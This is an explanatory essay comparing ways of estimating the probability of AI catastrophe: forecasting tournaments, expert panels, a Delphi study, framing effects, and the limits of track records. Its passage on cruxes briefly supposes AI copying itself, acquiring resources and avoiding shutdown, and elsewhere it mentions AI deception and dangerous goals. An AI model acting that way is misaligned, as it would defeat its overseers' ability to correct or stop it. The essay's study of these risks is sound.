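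The steps are rarely independent. An attacker learns from failed attempts, so a model that gives every attempt the same chance of success will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. It can represent a common cause directly, but it requires many more probabilities. An event with five yes-or-no causes can require 32, one for each combination of causes, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated ones.

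They also explain why the nuclear industry's methods don't transfer easily to AI. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a pump or valve can fail. A general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings, can produce errors that look like correct answers, and reaches its decisions in ways its developers don't fully understand. Some researchers therefore don't give a precise probability. Jackson and colleagues describe one framework that gives broad bands of risk and records the assumptions behind them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace several routes to extinction, collapse or permanent disempowerment and the barriers along each, but give no probability of extinction. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, and that evidence AI could cause severe harm doesn't show that it could remove every chance of recovery.

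*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to address the incomplete list of possibilities. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. One team would regularly write detailed scenarios to move events out of the last group, and a second team of insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate how likely and how costly each scenario is. Carpenter and colleagues expect this process to correct complacency, because it adds disasters missing from the historical record, and to restrain excessive pessimism, because a vague fear has to become a specific chain of events that an underwriter can examine.

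The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m., with the wind from the southwest. The insurers can estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers because they know which buildings and employees they cover.

However, in the passage that Carpenter and colleagues quote, the exercise requires only an estimate of the losses if the bomb goes off. In the simplest version of their model, the expected loss per year is the number of such events per year multiplied by the average loss. An AI disaster that would cost $500 billion has an expected cost of $500 million a year if its yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, and $5 million if it is 1 in 100,000. A more detailed scenario makes the $500 billion easier to estimate, but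 it can make the probability harder to estimate. The exact scenario will almost certainly not happen, so the underwriter has to decide how wide a class of similar disasters it represents and how often one of them would occur.

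## Surveys and tournaments that ask people for a number

Researchers who can't estimate each step of a catastrophe can still ask people for the overall probability. Respondents may base their answers on past frequencies, models, arguments or instinct. In several studies since 2022, AI specialists and forecasters have estimated the probability of AI catastrophe, and their answers differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

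### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Its research director, Ezra Karger, describes the design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and again in mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts in writing, and the institute offered money for persuading others.

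The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for questions about dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and those who predicted them best scored highest. This rewards knowing what other people think, which amounts to being right about the world only if those people are right. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes some evidence that people who score well this way also forecast well over short periods, but nobody knows whether that extends to long ones.

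The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The medians for AI were as follows.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
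| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI, so the often-quoted 3% is the median of a small group. The forecasts are also old, since participants made their last changes a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Individual answers varied much more than the medians. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that, depending on the risk, 3% to 6% of participants gave extinction a probability of exactly zero, and that most of these participants were superforecasters.

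### Gaps for other risks

Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear war too, but not for natural causes of extinction such as asteroids.

| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
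| Extinction from natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.9 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. But the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war was about seven times the superforecasters', nearly the same ratio as for AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* attributes much of the disagreement about nuclear extinction to uncertainty over nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, but there are long records of asteroid impacts, and the two groups agreed on the risk from natural causes.

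Karger concludes from this agreement that experts aren't simply more alarmed than superforecasters about everything. But general outlook also seems to matter, since participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to do the same for pathogens and nuclear war.

The tournament left out pathogen catastrophes because its funders worried that discussing them could spread dangerous information. The institute asked about them afterwards in a single survey, with no debate. The superforecasters' median forecasts were a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 and a 1% chance of one from a natural pathogen. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the best evidence on future biological catastrophes, but notes that experts and superforecasters disagreed substantially.

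The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen was 0.01%, compared with 2% in the 2008 Oxford conference survey. They considered extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen. Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, judged engineered pathogens about 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. His estimates run to 2120 and include existential catastrophes short of extinction, but these differences seem unlikely to account for the whole reversal.

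### Why debate changed so little

Four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence and updating on it. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when no outcome will show them wrong for decades. Karger and colleagues also report that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

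The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias, because someone with good reasons to expect the danger to arrive late would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. Overestimating other people's worry is clearly a mistake, but it is about other forecasters, not about AI.

In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants gave more mundane explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning by the time they came. He also said his team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comments suited such complicated subjects and would have preferred calls.

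Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk. The median for extinction by 2100 was 3% among all AI experts and 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth, which was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often talk to each other. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later check of the tournament's short-range forecasts, found no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about existential risk.

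A survey after the tournament suggests that some of the disagreement was about timing. Among respondents, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%, and the experts' had been 2%. When asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070, they gave medians of 1% and 6%. When the deadline for extinction was also moved to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' therefore fell from about nine to a little over two.

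### The sceptical and the concerned

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and a concerned group of 11 domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to existential risks, had suggested the concerned participants. The organisers chose the groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

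The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, partly over video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the other side's arguments.

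Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of mental work.

The organisers also looked for *cruxes*, questions with an answer by 2030 that would do the most to change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger says the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Coherence then determines what they should think if it doesn't happen. If *x* is their estimate in that case,

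0.1% = (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × *x*),

so *x* is about 0.09%. On the outcome they expected, the sceptics would hardly move at all. The organisers calculated that one of the top cruxes would, on average, close the gap between the median participants by only 1.2 of its 22.7 percentage points.

The groups differed much more about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the concerned group 40%. Besides having a later deadline, this question counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, so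 the figures can't show how much of the original gap was about timing.

These differences reflected a choice of reference class. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. The concerned group also trusted arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. One reader of the study suggested that this might result from their position, because anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a position requires them.

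### The 2026 expert panel

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts. According to *Introducing LEAP*, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

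The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026, of the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe. As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Respondents answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

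| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 if progress was rapid. The institute also calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk. The median ratio was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Some respondents thought a catastrophe would probably stay below the 10% threshold because earlier disasters would prompt governments to act.

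Each row assumes a particular scenario, so an overall probability of catastrophe would require weighting the rows by how likely each scenario is. The institute misreported such likelihoods in 2025, when it said that experts gave a similar rapid scenario a 23% chance and a slow one 28%. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality, so the answers were predicted vote shares. Someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected the report after readers, including titotal, pointed out the mistake. It doesn't affect the 2026 catastrophe forecasts, but using the 23% to weight them would repeat it.

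Panel medians can also hide wide disagreement. In an earlier wave, the panel forecast what share of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from AI-discovered drugs. The most optimistic quarter of experts said at least 50%, and the least optimistic quarter said 10% or less. Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, so the disagreement did not follow professional lines.

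Superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts for more extreme harms, but not for less extreme ones. They gave a median 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study based at MIT and the University of Queensland, reports much higher numbers. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk. For the risks in their own fields, they divided probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years.

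With no new safeguards from governments or companies, the average estimated probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both averages fell to 12%. The average for AI misalignment, in which systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, fell by 8 percentage points to 9%. No risk's average fell below 5%.

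These figures are so much higher largely because "catastrophic" here covers much smaller disasters. The threshold could be met by, for example, one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

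The Delphi study's estimates are hard to reconcile with the expert panel's, even though both use a figure of $100 billion. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 and, if one occurs, a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031, which together imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, although their threshold was a million deaths and the panel's was only 50. The Delphi experts also counted harms to democracy and privacy, which may explain part of the difference, and the two groups may also disagree about the risk.

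| Study | What counts | Deadline | Assumption | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | None | 2.13% (superforecasters), 12% (AI experts) |
| 2023 follow-up | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | None | 0.12% (sceptics), 20% (concerned) |
| 2026 expert panel | 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 | 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
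| Delphi study | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | 2030 | No new safeguards | Up to 21.5% for a single risk |

The first three rows are medians, while the Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, but this measures uncertainty about the experts' average, not the range of their answers, which differed sharply at the catastrophic end.

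The 24 Delphi figures can't simply be combined either. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation, because the risks probably depend on each other and nobody asked the experts for a joint probability.

Other researchers can also leave out which group gave an estimate when they quote it. Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI, but that was the AI experts' median, about eight times the superforecasters' median.

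### Who answers

People who already worry about AI may be more willing to spend weeks forecasting disasters. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement suggested that joining such a tournament is an odd choice for an expert in another field, so it attracts people unusually open to strange ideas. The organisers cautioned that those who signed up were not representative of the experts in their fields.

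The Delphi panel in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* included university professors, staff of government AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies. But Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for such a study may be more concerned than other experts, and that asking them only about their own specialities may have raised the numbers further. Specialists may worry more because they know more or because worry led them to specialise, and we can't tell which from their answers.

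In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard presenting the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment before the talk was about 50%, ten times the median in the survey of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they accept that a talk with such a title probably attracted people who were already worried.

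Of roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered both before and after the talk, and their median estimate rose to about 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Newcomers' estimates moved more after one evening with one speaker than the tournament participants' estimates had after four months of debate.

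### Percentages and "1 in X"

The wording of a question can affect the answer far more than who answers it. As part of the tournament project, the institute surveyed 912 American college graduates. Asked for percentages, they gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI, both close to the experts' medians. In a follow-up survey of the same group, the institute first showed people ten examples of probabilities, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), lightning killing a person (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

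The public's lower number, 1 in 15 million, is hardly more believable than the higher one. Superforecasters and experts both put extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000, roughly 600 times higher than the public's figure for all causes. The examples may have produced the new answer just as the percentage scale produced the old one. The new answer is close to the chance of becoming president, so many people may have looked for the rarest event on the list and rated extinction as slightly less likely.

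The survey both changed the format and added the examples, so it can't show which had the larger effect. Readers of the announcement proposed giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group the "1 in X" format with more common examples, such as rolling a five on a die. Either format can influence the answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies over percentages for chances below 1%, but warns that some readers take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number.

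Other surveys of the public also suggest that many people have no stable number to report. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, says that in its earlier work the median American estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. In another survey it describes, people named three possible causes of extinction in their own words, and only about 7% of the Americans mentioned AI. Many respondents may therefore be considering extinction from AI for the first time when a survey asks them how probable it is.

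An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The tournament offers some support for this, since superforecasters answering in percentages still gave AI extinction by 2030 a probability of 0.0001%, or one in a million. The Harvard experts' reluctance to change their views also fits the reply, although they were responding to arguments rather than to different formats.

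A critic pointed out, however, that the effect could be hundreds of times weaker on experts than on the public and still change the experts' estimates a thousandfold, which would turn the AI experts' 3% into 1 in 33,000. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning experts to one format or the other. After the tournament, the organisers included finding better ways to elicit low probabilities in their research plans in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. In 2024 Karger said that researchers still didn't know how to elicit them, and nobody appears to have published a test of the "1 in X" effect on experts.

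## Whether a forecaster's record carries over to rare catastrophes

When AI specialists and superforecasters give very different probabilities of catastrophe, one way to choose between them is to compare their track records. Forecasters build these records on questions whose answers become known, such as who will win an election or how well an AI system will do on an exam. The records help us judge forecasts of catastrophes only if skill at answering such questions carries over to rare catastrophes.

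The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record carries over to rare catastrophes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving any evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. The record would be no reason to believe the Earth landing prediction, because predicting elections is too different from predicting aliens. Predicting an AI catastrophe is closer to ordinary forecasting, because it depends partly on technical progress and on how governments behave, and people have records of forecasting both.

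### Forecasts over a few months

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, America's military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. Many foreign policy analysts still prefer such phrases to numbers because they think world politics is too complex for a number to mean much.

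Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether forecasts lose accuracy when they are made less precise. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in tournaments run by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category and checked how much worse the Brier scores became. With only two categories, a forecast of 5% becomes 25%. If the exact numbers were arbitrary, rounding should not worsen the scores, and it might even improve those of overconfident forecasters.

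| Scale | Categories | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official wording scale of 2015 | 7, unequal | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Older official scale | 7, equal | 1.9% | 40% |
| Low, medium or high confidence | 3 | 12% | 236% |
| "We judge that" or its opposite | 2 | 31% | 562% |

The superforecasters' average losses look so large partly because their original errors were tiny, so a small increase is a large percentage. Their median losses were much lower, ranging from 1.7% on the 2015 scale to 142% with two categories. Still, every group lost accuracy on the 2015 scale, including untrained people who worked alone. The project named its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters at the end of each year, and they generally stayed ahead the following year, which would be unlikely if they had just been lucky.

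This is good evidence that credences about one-off political events can contain real information. Nobody had a frequency for the fall of a particular government, yet the difference between a 60% forecast and a 70% forecast was measurably informative. But the average forecast was made only 76 days before its question closed. The results are also weak evidence about very small probabilities. Using a scale with more than about 11 categories, each roughly nine percentage points wide, did not detectably improve the average superforecaster's accuracy. When Friedman and colleagues checked their results with the logarithmic score, they had to replace every 0% forecast with 1% to avoid infinite penalties. Nearly a fifth of all the forecasts were either 0% or 100%. The data don't show whether forecasters can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

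### Forecasts over 25 years

Long-range forecasts with known outcomes are rare, because somebody has to record them and then wait. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and another 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and left out implausible outcomes, such as Iceland acquiring nuclear weapons, because they would have made the task too easy.

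Specialists did better than other well-educated forecasters on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The specialists also beat a simple rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

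On borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 to the others' 0.092. Errors on borders grew about two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast as errors on nuclear weapons did. Forecasters still had some skill at 25 years. Their Brier score for borders was about 0.15, while giving every case the true 25-year rate of change would have scored about 0.17.

The specialists' success on nuclear weapons depends on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries whose status changed. These changes count ten times in the results because forecasters answered questions about some of them in both years and over several periods. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and chose from an 11-point scale with nothing between 0% and 10%. 65% of their answers were 0%. Tetlock and colleagues treat the results as a reason to do better studies rather than a final judgment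 on long-range forecasting.

The 1997 group also gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Within | Proliferation specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists' averages are fairly consistent with one another. A constant risk that adds up to 5% in 10 years adds up to 12% in 25 years and 40% in 100. At a constant risk, the other forecasters' 13% in 10 years would imply 75% in 100 years, far above the 42% they gave.

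There was no nuclear war by 2022, so the specialists have the better Brier score so far, 0.01 compared with 0.06. But when an event hasn't happened, the lowest forecast always gets the best score, so the result doesn't show that the specialists' 5% was closer to the truth than the others' 13%. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, and the ranking reversed, with the specialists at 0.85 and the others at 0.73. For 2047 and 2097, the two groups' forecasts are so close that it makes no difference which group is more skilled.

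### The first results from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers a more direct test, because the same people forecast both short-term questions and the risk of extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these. Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical participant failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

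This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that changed slowly. A formula that predicts no change will do well on such questions until something changes.

Both groups underestimated AI. They had given the following probabilities to results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
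| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times more than they did. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both questions.

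The olympiad result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were poorly calibrated. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave 2.3% to each of 38 independent events, there would be a 59% chance of at least one happening. The result does favour the experts over the superforecasters by nearly four to one, because the experts gave it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. The four AI results weren't independent, since they all came from the rapid improvement of language models, and anyone who missed that was likely to forecast all four badly. Multiplying their probabilities, which would give odds of about 65 to one, would therefore overstate the evidence.

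Participants' overall accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their long-run estimates. The short-range results therefore don't support preferring the experts' higher estimates of AI risk because of their better record on AI progress, or trusting the superforecasters' low estimates because of their record. The lack of correlation is also weak evidence, since 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and a rough measure tends to hide any correlation that exists.

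A survey of a very different group had a similar result. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed 421 people's forecasts about AI in 2025. Most worked or studied in AI, half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their median forecasts for AI test scores were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they predicted 40% and the best system got 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise one of its risk ratings from "medium" to "high", which it did. The rating covers the risk that its models could help create biological, chemical or nuclear threats. Those who expected machines to outperform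 people by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of forecasts could not show which group was right about the longer run.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was almost the same.

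On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes how Alpöge worked with Anthropic's AI system Claude and released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The median expert had given this achievement a one in five chance of happening by 2030, but it took 14 months.

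The panel's written reasons help explain what went wrong. Some experts who gave low probabilities argued that current AI could only apply known techniques, or that a problem of this kind would require a new sort of system. The proof refutes the prediction they based on these arguments. Others cited the question's rule that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says it is. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and the one earlier prize took more than seven years. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute won't award this one on the basis of a computer check alone, because mathematicians also have to understand the proof. The answer to the question will therefore be "no" for 2027, and could still be "no" for 2030, even though an AI system has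 helped to solve one of the problems.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median of 20%. Someone could also reach 20% by putting the chance of a proof by 2028 at 50% and the chance that the prize institute would then recognise it by 2030 at 40%. The panel's number therefore combines a forecast about mathematics with one about a prize committee, which makes it hard to tell how wrong the experts were about the mathematics. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 18 forecasters had given about a 27% chance before 2030 on a stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which required AI to work on its own.

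The proof should still change some minds. A quarter of the panel had given at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter 10% or less. If the experts were all forecasting the mathematics, the proof would favour the optimists by at least five to one. A reader who had trusted both camps equally should then go from 50% to at least 83% confidence in the optimists.

But the optimists were right about how fast AI would improve, and a forecast of catastrophe also depends on what that progress leads to. In the panel's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. If someone raises their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 50%, and slow progress is treated as the only alternative, these figures imply that their estimate of the risk should rise from 3.6% to 6%. But the proof is almost no evidence about whether the risk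 from rapid progress is 0.1% or 90%.

### How many forecasts it takes to expose an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, even if skill did carry over from one subject to another, a forecaster's record can't be used to tell whether they exaggerate very small risks. Someone who says 1% when the truth is 0.1% adds only 0.00008 to their expected Brier score, a difference easily hidden by ordinary errors on other questions.

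Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how many forecasts it would take to notice that a forecaster overstates small probabilities. They compare two imaginary forecasters, F and G, on events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so if the true probability is 0.2%, G reports 1%. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better average logarithmic score than G, and about a trillion for a better average Brier score.

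The derivation is short. Let *ε* be G's minimum of 0.01. On an event with a true probability *p* below *ε*, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (*ε* − *p*)², which averages *ε*²/3. Only a share *ε* of all events are this unlikely, so F's average lead over all events is

*ε* × *ε*²/3 = *ε*³/3, or about 0.0000003.

On the logarithmic score the lead is about *ε*²/4, or 0.000025. Both are tiny compared with luck. The score on a single event has a standard deviation *σ* of about 0.2 for the Brier score and 0.5 for the logarithmic one. Averaging over *N* events each reduces the effect of luck, and F has a 95% chance of coming out ahead when

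*N* = 5.4 × *σ*² / lead².

This gives about 2 trillion events for the Brier score and 2 billion for the logarithmic score. The second figure is about 20 times theirs because they used only powers of *ε* and left out the constants.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G forecast *different* events, and most of the luck in the comparison comes from one of them facing more surprising outcomes than the other. If they answer the same questions, as people in a tournament do, every surprise affects both of them. The number of questions needed to tell them apart then falls to the order of 100,000. Most of those questions are useless, because F and G score identically whenever the true probability is 1% or more. An organiser who wanted to identify G would ask only about events with probabilities below 1%, and would need roughly a thousand questions.

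| Comparison | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F and G forecast different events | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Both forecast the same events | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Both forecast the same events, all below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

Simple counting confirms the last row. If G assigns 1% to each of 1,400 events, G expects about 14 to happen. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so about seven will. If G's forecasts were right, seven or fewer would happen only about 3% of the time.

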